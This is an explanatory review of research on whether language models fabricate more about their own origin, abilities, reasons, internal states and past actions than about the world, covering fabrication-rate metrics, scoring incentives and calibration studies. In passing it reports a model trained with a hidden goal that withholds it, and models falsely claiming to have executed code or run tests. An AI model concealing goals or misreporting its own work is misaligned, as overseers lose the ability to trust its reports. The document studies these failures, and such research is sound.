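# Do language models fabricate more about their own workings than about the world?

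## What counts as making something up, and how it is measured

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false, including wrong dates, invented court cases and references to papers that don't exist. Researchers usually call this hallucination, and much of their work on it concerns facts about the world. But people also ask a chatbot about itself, for example which company trained it, whether it can read a scanned invoice, why it recommended one drug over another, or whether it ran the tests it reported as passing. Models answer these questions just as fluently, and they sometimes make up the answers.

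A *world question* has the same answer whichever model is asked. A *self question* is about the model's own origin, behaviour, reasons, internal state or past actions, and a *self-report* is a model's answer to a self question. Putting matched questions of both kinds to the same models could in principle settle whether models fabricate more in self-reports than in answers about the world, but no such experiment appears to exist. The evidence comes from studies that each cover part of the comparison. They define and count fabrication differently, and the choice of counting method can reverse the result.

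### How a model comes to write a false sentence

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a sentence is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it. During pretraining, the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make text from a huge collection more probable. The collection has no labels marking sentences as true or false.

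Language models learn recurring patterns very well. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast spelling and grammar with arbitrary facts, such as the birthday of someone who appears in a single obituary. A model has processed so many sentences containing "was born on" that it has learned that a date comes next and what dates look like. It can therefore produce a well-formed date even if it never learned the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

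Later stages of training teach models, with partial success, not to guess when they lack information. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is active by default leads the model to reply that it lacks the information. When a question concerns something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, an internal pattern that represents known entities suppresses this circuit and the model answers. When asked about an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model declines. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" pattern by hand, the model claimed quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention if the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation,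 but in these cases at least, the pattern that triggers an answer can be active when the model lacks the information to answer correctly.

### Fabrication, lying, doubt and silence

*Fabrication* is a specific claim, false or without grounds, that a model states as fact when it could have expressed doubt or declined to answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar distinction using the older term, "hallucination". It defines a hallucination as a confident wrong answer and puts replies that begin "I am not sure but maybe" in a separate category, because they signal doubt to the reader. Kim and colleagues reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought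 researchers should keep hallucination separate from uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

A liar believes a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it. Fabrication requires neither that belief nor that intent. Some researchers prefer the word confabulation, which Kim and colleagues trace to clinical descriptions of patients who fill gaps in memory with false stories without intending to deceive. Anthropic uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term bullshit for talk with no regard for whether it is true. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes reported a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of inside the model. Even if such an answer is right, the number is ungrounded and the account of the calculation is false. A transcript alone seldom shows whether a false answer was a lie or a fabrication, and scorers normally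 count both as wrong.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) points out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. The second can still be correct if X turns out to be false. A model that dates an event "probably in September" and is off by a month has made an honest error.

Leaving something out is also different from making something up. Anthropic studied a variant of Claude that had been deliberately trained to have a hidden goal, and found it reluctant to reveal that goal when asked directly. Withholding the goal can mislead, but it involves no false statement to count. Naming a different goal would have been a false claim. An explanation can do both, by omitting the factor that decided an answer and citing another that had no effect.

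### Five kinds of self question

To judge whether a claim is false, a scorer has to compare it with something. Liu and colleagues call this the reference world, which may be a source document, a database or a log, and they want evaluators to name it because the same claim can be true against one reference and false against another. Suppose a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is correct about the real world. For questions about the model itself, the *ground truth*, meaning the independent record or measurement that determines whether an answer is correct, depends on the kind of fact.

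| Kind of self question | Example | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and training | Which company trained you? | The developer's documents |
| Behaviour and ability | Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes? | The model's own answers over many trials |
| Reasons for an answer | Why did you choose option B? | Experiments that change the suspected cause |
| Present internal state | Is there an unusual concept in your processing right now? | Activations that researchers have measured or altered |
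| Past actions | Did you run the tests before you reported that they passed? | Logs |

The behaviour example comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). Its answer key is made by putting the questions to the model and counting its answers. Each question has to be asked more than once because the software usually picks tokens partly at random.

A model's reasons for its answers are harder to check. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. Inside the model, they found two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that determines its last digit. A human marker would have accepted Claude's explanation, so checking explanations against human rationales can miss this kind of error. *Do LLMs Lie About What They Use?* criticises that practice and requires an explanation to reflect the model's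 internal computation, however sensible it sounds.

Researchers can check a model's answers about its internal state against its activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. They can add the pattern for a known concept to the activations and ask whether the model notices. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) treats success at this task as a separate ability from a model's knowledge of its own answers and behaviour. Research covers the five kinds unevenly. According to *Don't Ask* (2026), most work on what models know about themselves concerns factual self-knowledge, such as whether a model can tell which questions it is able to answer. There are also large question sets about a model's identity and situation, including one in *Me, Myself, and AI* with over 13,000 questions in seven task categories.

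Ordinary conversation includes both questions about the world, such as "What is the capital of Mongolia?", and questions about the model itself, such as "Do you know the capital of Mongolia?" A model that answers "I don't know" to the first question is also making a self-report.

### Declining to answer, and stating confidence

*Abstention* means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports that three models (GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4) declined between 49% and 56% of its benchmark questions, which it considers too many for a useful assistant.

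A model can also fail to abstain in two separate ways. It may give a wrong answer to a question that has a right one, or it may answer a question as asked even though its premise is false. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five small models on real questions from an internet forum, half of which had a false premise. The models' confidence in generating their answers was almost useless for detecting false premises, scoring between 0.49 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Statistical readouts of the models' internal states did better, at 0.69 to 0.78. Larger models may behave differently. Questions about a model's own workings invite the second failure, since a user who asks Claude why it carried the 1 has already assumed that it did.

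In some studies, the model gives a numerical confidence along with its answer. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims are true. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician A. P. Dawid, illustrate it with a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain.

A common score for such forecasts goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its usual modern form, the *Brier score* is the mean of (p − y)² over all claims, where p is the stated probability that a claim is true, and y is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model makes four claims at 90% confidence and three are true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score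 is 0.84/4 = 0.21. If the model had instead given every claim 75%, which matches its record, it would have scored about 0.19. At 50%, it would have scored 0.25.

The model that gives 75% every time is perfectly calibrated on these four claims, but its numbers do not help identify the false one. If it gave 95% to the three true claims and 20% to the false one, its score would fall to about 0.01. So a model could be well calibrated about itself on average and still be unable to tell its true self-reports from its false ones.

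### Two ways to fabricate more

Most studies sort answers into right, wrong and abstained, and calculate rates from the counts, rather than asking models for probabilities. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 difficult factual questions to 36 models and told them to answer only if confident. When the question was the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" was correct, "25" was partly correct, "28.0" was wrong, and a reply that the model was not certain of the value counted as an abstention. The paper divided the number of wrong answers by the number of all answers that were not fully correct. If there is no category for partly correct answers, this is the *fabrication rate*, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions. It measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it fails to produce the right answer.

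A model that knows more can still have a higher hallucination rate than one that knows less. In that study, GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the best accuracy, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its rate was 26%. Newer models have even lower rates. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%.

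Other researchers use the name "hallucination rate" for different fractions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, has nearly the same ratio as Jackson and colleagues. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, and reports separately the share of wrong answers among those the model gave. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues, also counts errors out of all questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it lists the following results for two OpenAI models:

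| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26/78 = 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75/76 = 99% |

Here the two counts agree about which model is worse, because both models know about equally much. They can disagree when one set of questions is much harder than the other, and that may well be the situation with self questions. Take an imaginary model that gets 100 questions of each sort:

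| Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong out of all | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 60 | 24 | 16 | 24% | 24/40 = 60% |
| Self | 20 | 32 | 48 | 32% | 32/80 = 40% |

This model gives more wrong answers about itself (32) than about the world (24). It doesn't give the right answer to 80 self questions and 40 world questions. In those cases, it makes up an answer 40% of the time for self questions and 60% of the time for world questions. The larger number of failures on self questions outweighs the lower rate of fabrication. Someone who already has an answer from the model may care more about the share of its answers that are wrong, which is 62% (32/52) for self questions and 29% (24/84) for world questions.

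"Fabricates more" can therefore mean that false claims are more frequent, or that the model is more likely to make up an answer when it lacks the right one. Only the second, the fabrication rate, bears directly on whether models more often fail to say "I don't know" when they should. A study's format often determines which of the two it can measure. If researchers accept only yes or no, the model cannot abstain, so every miss counts as a fabrication and the fabrication rate is 100% by construction. Such a study can still show how often self-reports are wrong, but chance distorts the comparison with questions about the world, since a blind guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and about once in 365 times on a birthday.

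Answer keys also have gaps. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer missing from the key may still be valid, so a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination. The problem is probably worse for questions about the model itself, because a developer's documents can leave out facts about training and a log can omit an action the model took.

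## Theoretical reasons to expect more fabrication about oneself, or less

The most developed theory of fabrication is about facts in the world. Kalai and colleagues attribute fabrication to the statistics of pretraining and the way developers grade models afterwards. Both parts of their argument also have consequences for questions about the model itself, which they do not discuss.

### Why rare facts produce errors

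Pretraining pushes a model to match the whole range of text in its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which does this well will still make errors on facts it has no way to learn, even if every training document is true. A model could avoid falsehoods by always writing "I don't know" or by copying out error-free training documents at random, but it would not match the data well.

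The proof compares writing statements with sorting them. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones of the kind found in the training data and half random but plausible errors. Any language model can sort this pile if we label a statement true when the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and false otherwise. The error rate when the model writes is then related to its error rate when it sorts:

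error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses to a question, and E is the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off, and pretraining tends to make it small. For a birthday, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.005. If a well-calibrated model misclassifies 10% of statements about birthdays, at least about 19% of its answers about birthdays will be wrong.

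Sorting true statements from false ones is hard for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. For these, Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in a sample, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. Country capitals, by contrast, appear often in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong.

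This result applies only to pretrained models that are close to calibrated. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer what it can look up or calculate, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never fabricate. Later training could in principle bring language models closer to this, so the theory needs a second part to explain why they still guess.

### When guessing pays

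Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gives only a little. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they favour models that guess.

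A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's probability of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). If the model is 80% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. If it is 60% sure, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. With t = 0 there is no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

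Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the scoring rule, so that a model can adjust how often it guesses. When they tried this on four leading models of late 2025, with penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The calculation assumes that the grader recognises every wrong answer. If the grader catches only a fraction q of them and gives the rest full marks, the threshold becomes 1 − (1 − t)/q. With t = 0.75 and a grader who catches half the wrong answers, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model is more than 50% sure. If the grader catches fewer than a quarter of them, answering always has the higher expected score, even when the model is certain to be wrong. A penalty that discourages guesses about birthdays could therefore fail completely for claims that nobody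 can check.

### The case for more fabrication about oneself

Many self-reports are hard to check. Someone rating a chatbot's answers can look up a birthday, but usually can't look up why the model recommended one drug over another. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that human raters prefer confident, complete answers to hedged ones, and that training on their preferences teaches models to sound sure. The argument is philosophical, with examples, and it also applies to questions about the world. The problem would be worse for self-reports if raters catch fewer false self-reports than false claims about the world.

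Halstead and Westover describe a case of this kind. They told o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, to run a piece of code by hand, exactly as written. Models sometimes claim to have completed such tasks when they haven't. Halstead and Westover suggest that training may be the cause. The program that scores answers during training doesn't have access to the reasoning, so a false claim to have followed the steps may score better than an admission that the model didn't. They offer this as one hypothesis among others and propose experiments to distinguish them.

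Training text also contains little about any particular new model. Developers collect most of it before the model exists, so many facts about the model are missing altogether, which is worse than being rare. Developers can add some of these facts later, such as the name of the company that made the model, but no document records why the model chose one answer over another a minute ago. The argument from rare facts is therefore stronger for a model's reasons and internal states than for its origin.

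A model's lack of training data about itself is a weaker reason to expect fabrication where models resemble one another. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Counting letters is hard partly because models process tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of letters. People have written a lot about this weakness, and a new model could use that text to report correctly that it may miscount letters, even without any information about itself in particular.

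To fabricate an answer, a model must have something plausible to write in place of the right one, and its training data contains plenty of material for self-reports. People often explain their choices and describe how they spent their time, and older chatbots introduce themselves in many published conversations. These statements may have been true of whoever made them but become false when a new model repeats them, as when Claude repeats ChatGPT's statement "OpenAI trained me."

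The theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* deals badly with sentences whose truth depends on who is speaking, such as "OpenAI trained me." It extends an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, that framework has no separate notion of truth and counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of training documents. "OpenAI trained me" would then be a fact whichever model wrote it. The newer version does separate valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training data contain no errors. That assumption fails for sentences like this one, and Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when it fails.

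The last reason to expect more fabrication is that nothing in pretraining guarantees a connection between what a model computes and what it reports about the computation. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes the strongest version of this argument. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the software runs the model again to predict more tokens. A real explanation would draw on the training data, parameters or activations that produced the output. If the model cannot access this information, its explanation cannot reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but it doesn't ground the explanation in how the model produced the answer.

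Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they appear to explain. In one of his examples, New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, but it answered that they were, using the same kind of process that had produced the invented cases.

The argument holds only if models lack access to information about their own workings, and part of that information may well be accessible. Nearly all current language models are transformers. When a transformer writes a new token, it draws on intermediate results from its processing of earlier tokens, including the ones that led to the answer it is now explaining. Sarkar's argument shows that a model can produce a fluent explanation without using any of these results, but not that models never use them. *Me,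 Myself, and π* (2026) claims causal evidence that some introspective abilities arise through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), models learned to make good decisions long before they could report faithfully on them, and faithful reporting then emerged sharply. So further training can close the gap between how well a model does a task and how well it describes how it does it.

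Missing text and a missing connection both reduce the number of right answers, but they don't raise the fabrication rate by themselves, because a model without the answer could still output "I don't know". The plausible filler and the unchecked rewards would make it answer anyway.

### The case for less

A model never has direct access to Adam Kalai's birth certificate, but its own state is present while it answers. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this with hunger, which you can feel but other people have to infer from your face or from what you tell them. A model has *privileged access* if it has information about itself that an outsider with the same inputs and behavioural data lacks. If models have this access and use it, some questions about themselves should be easier for them than obscure questions about the world.

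A correct self-report isn't enough to show privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that Comsa and Shanahan found a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are picked, after writing a sentence. But a different model given the same prompt and sentence can also infer the temperature, and self-reflection doesn't improve accuracy. *Don't Ask* cites similar results, in which classifiers given only the input matched a model's apparent introspection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed.

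How a model gets an answer about itself right matters less for fabrication than for introspection. A model might predict how it would answer a question by working out its answer and reporting that. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) counts this self-simulation as privileged access, but says introspection also requires what it calls second-order computation. A user who only wants an accurate prediction can ignore that second condition.

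Some questions about a model's own actions don't require introspection. If a user asks whether the model ran the tests, and the conversation includes a record of every command, the model can read the answer there, as could any other model. When such a record is available, many questions about past actions are easier than recalling someone's birthday. But some products remove a model's earlier reasoning before the next turn, and long sessions can exceed the amount of text the model can process. If the relevant text is no longer available, the model can't read the answer, and the user may not know that anything has changed.

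Developers can also prepare answers to the few common questions about who made a chatbot, which would be impractical for millions of birthdays. Where no good answer exists, they can have the model give a disclaimer. Sarkar proposes that a model asked to explain its output should first say that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the output, labelled as something other than an explanation. This could bring the fabrication rate for such questions close to zero without the model knowing anything more about itself. But the disclaimer is itself a self-report, so if the model can explain some of its behaviour, a blanket denial is false and replaces explanations that would have been right.

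Training can also improve the reports themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a 2025 experiment on how models weigh the attributes of different options. The weights two models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. After the researchers trained them on examples of accurate self-reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 in areas the training hadn't covered.

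Finally, a model may use the same confidence signal for questions about itself and questions about the world. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) cites a finding that the mechanism for recognizing whether a model knows an entity appears to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve information about it. If a similar check also covers questions about the model itself, training it to admit ignorance about obscure people might also train it to admit ignorance about its own workings. This would make the two fabrication rates similar.

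The early evidence for a shared signal is weak. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) altered the internal states of eight models and asked them to report on the change. Only two models' confidence predicted whether their reports were correct, with scores of 0.65 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The model that scored 0.65, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was more confident on average when the researchers had only pretended to alter its state (0.86) than when they had altered it (0.62). These are small models, and larger ones may do better.

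### What would confirm or refute each premise

Experiments can test most of these premises separately, and several of them could be true at once for different kinds of self question.

| Premise | Finding that would support it | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Graders seldom have an answer key for self questions | Models make more false claims about things the grader could not check during training | False claims are equally common whether or not the grader could check them |
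| Little training text is about this model | Models do worst on facts about themselves that no document records | Models do equally well on documented and undocumented facts about themselves |
| Text about people and older chatbots supplies filler | Wrong self-reports mostly fit a human or another chatbot | Wrong self-reports show no such pattern |
| Nothing guarantees a connection from computation to report | Researchers change the cause of an answer and the stated reason stays the same | The stated reason changes with the cause, even when the text gives no clue to it |
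| The model's state is available while it answers | A model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider trained on the same data | The outsider does equally well |
| The transcript may be in view | Models fabricate less about past actions when they have the record | They fabricate as much with the record as without it |
| Developers can train set answers or disclaimers | The trained response carries over to new wordings and related questions | It appears only for the wordings used in training |
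| One confidence signal serves both kinds of question | A signal that predicts errors about the world also predicts errors in self-reports | The signal predicts only errors about the world |

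## Tests with an answer key: facts about the world and facts about the model

To say that models fabricate more about themselves, you need to know how often they fabricate about the world. That rate varies widely between current models, so there is no single figure.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, the factual test described earlier, in October 2026. The company says the new version drops questions that had become too easy or were public, corrects faulty ones and adds new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The October rates below come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from its November results. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

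| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

When GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't give the right answer, it makes up an answer about three times in five. Argon does so about one time in 25 and otherwise declines to answer. All four are strong recent models built on similar technology, so the gap probably comes more from how their developers trained them than from any general limit of language models.

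A low rate can also mean that a model declines almost everything. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a listing of results for many models, is 1%, from a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. Carbon's 11% is more impressive because Carbon also had the best overall AA-Omniscience score in October, and that score depends on right answers too.

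The rates change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, but the questions had changed by then, so the higher figure doesn't show that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

Because models fabricate answers to world questions at such different rates, a model's fabrication rate for self-reports has to be compared with its own rate for world questions. A self-report rate of 30%, for example, would be well below GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for world questions but more than seven times Argon's.

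AA-Omniscience also doesn't show why a model lacks an answer. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, separated four reasons. They wrote 3,000 questions, split equally among invented people, places and works; events after the model's training data ends; obscure but documented facts; and documents with the answer blacked out. In August 2026 they put the questions to 14 models, with search and written reasoning switched off. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave an unhedged false answer to 11% of the questions, and GPT-4o mini did so for 65%. If hedged answers count as abstentions, the two models' fabrication rates are about 11% and 70%. A program sorted the answers, and it exaggerated the differences between models when compared with human coders on 560 of them.

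Models that handled invented names well also tended to handle recent events and obscure facts well, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. The models ranked differently on the blacked-out documents. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented names and first on documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented names and eleventh on documents. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a link between the document test and the others. Still, if a model can be good at detecting gaps in its memory but poor at detecting gaps in a document, there is little reason to assume that either skill extends to gaps in what it can report about itself.

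### Stated confidence as a self-report

When a model says it is 90% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it makes a claim about Australia and a claim about itself. The claim about itself is that it is right nine times out of ten when it is this confident. Researchers can check both claims with the same set of questions, so studies of confidence already combine tests about the world with tests about the model.

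Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced two measures in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that later studies still use. For P(True), the researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability the model gives to the token "true". P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that models could learn to make this prediction. Many commercial products don't reveal token probabilities, so researchers often ask the model to state its confidence instead.

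A model might make up such a number when someone asks for it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, Gemma's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A transformer can't use later tokens when it processes an earlier one, so Gemma's activations at the line break can't depend on the request. Yet the researchers could raise or lower the rating by changing those activations. Changing the activations at the next token had no effect.

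Kumaran and colleagues then copied the line-break activations from a question that Gemma had rated with low confidence into one that it had rated with high confidence. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions didn't produce this drop. Gemma therefore seems to evaluate its answer right after writing it, store the result and use it later when a user asks for a rating. The stored result also contained more information than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In this case at least, a self-report draws on the model's internal state, which counts against the strongest form of Sarkar's argument that models' accounts of themselves have no connection to that state.

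The report can still be wrong if the evaluation behind it is poor. Researchers often measure the quality of that evaluation with AUC, the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Gemma scored 0.71 on trivia questions, where 0.5 is chance level.

One explanation for the poor scores is that models have better information than they report. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same questions 50 times to measure how often it was right, then looked for a pattern in its activations that predicted this accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B they found one that correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A different pattern predicted the confidence the model stated. Each pattern is a direction in the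 space of possible activations, and the two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles, so the result shows only that the model makes little use of its accuracy signal when it states its confidence.

How researchers ask for confidence also matters. When Qwen2.5-7B only had to rate its confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned (+0.26). When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, they were opposed (−0.63). Miao and Ungar then read the accuracy signal in one run and used it to adjust the stated confidence in another. This improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, which suggests that some of the overconfidence is a failure to report information the model already has. Their models are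 much smaller than Gemma 3 27B, and Gemma gave its ratings after its answer was complete, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

Training a model to act as a chat assistant seems to widen the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after this training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, but the average gap grew by 13.1 points.

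They also found that a model's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They showed models the same answers to multiple-choice questions, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 points when measured by P(True) and by more than 25 points when models chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". This attribution was no evidence that an answer was correct, because the researchers supplied all four options in turn, three of them wrong, rather than only answers the model had picked and might have had good reason to trust.

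*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports the worst result. In four families of small open models (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral), the AUC of stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, which means that a fabricated answer had higher confidence than a right one in roughly two of every three comparisons. Confidence was highest on questions about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The paper gives neither a results table nor a full procedure for this test, so the result is weaker evidence than the other studies. These models may have done so much worse than Gemma because many of their questions were designed to provoke fabrication, while Gemma answered ordinary trivia.

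Sometimes it isn't clear what a confidence figure refers to. Şenol and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate message and told models to report 0 if they had given no answer. Individual models did so after 7% to 80% of their abstentions. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet often gave values such as 0.95, which may have expressed confidence in the decision to abstain. A scorer who took these values as confidence in an answer would record serious errors that the models hadn't made.

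Calibration and knowing when to abstain were also different skills. GPT-5.4-mini abstained less often than any other model in the study except GPT-4o mini, but when it did answer, its stated confidence was the second-best calibrated of the 14. Asking it how sure it was would therefore have given information that its answers alone didn't.

### Familiar names

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, and that recognising a name switches this default off. A model may have plenty of information about a politician but none about where she went to school, and her familiar name can still lead it to answer a question about her schooling.

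Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a related problem in two small models. Llama-3-8B's training data often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago. This can help the model answer correctly that he worked there, but it can also lead it to say he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. To find errors of this kind, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. If the output changed a lot, the error depended on what the model had learned about that person, but if it changed little, the model had produced something plausible while hardly using the name.

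Llama-3-8B made 1,406 errors like the one about Obama, where a real association misled it, and 7,381 where it made up an answer with little use of the name. Detectors that read the model's internal state caught the made-up answers well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93. They scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on the errors caused by real associations, because the model processed them much as it does correct answers. Training the model to decline also worked better on the made-up answers. It learned to decline 82% of the questions that had led to them, but only 33% of those where a real association had misled it.

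Such errors are concentrated among famous subjects. They made up about 29% of Llama-3-8B's errors about the most popular people and things, but about 1% for the least popular. A model's own name may well be familiar to it, and so may many statements about chatbots. If the same process applies to questions about itself, a model could answer them out of familiarity, and its internal state would be of little use for detecting the errors. Neither study tested this.

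### How much the question gives away

If a model declines a question about a minor medieval battle but answers one about the French Revolution, it may have detected a gap in its own memory, or it may have detected that questions about minor battles are hard for almost anyone. Only a gap in memory would count as information about the model itself.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how much the second explanation accounts for. They trained a predictor on Llama-3-8B's record of right and wrong answers. It used a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and had access only to the question, not to Llama's internal state. On new questions, it predicted whether Llama would be right with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.83, depending on the dataset. They call this score the Approximate Question-side Effect,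 or AQE.

On ParaRel, the dataset with the highest AQE, a predictor that read Llama's internal state scored 0.89, only slightly better than the 0.83 scored by one that saw only the question. Much of what looked like self-knowledge was therefore available to an outsider who had seen Llama's results on similar questions. One reason is that Llama did much better on some topics than others, so the topic was a good predictor of its results.

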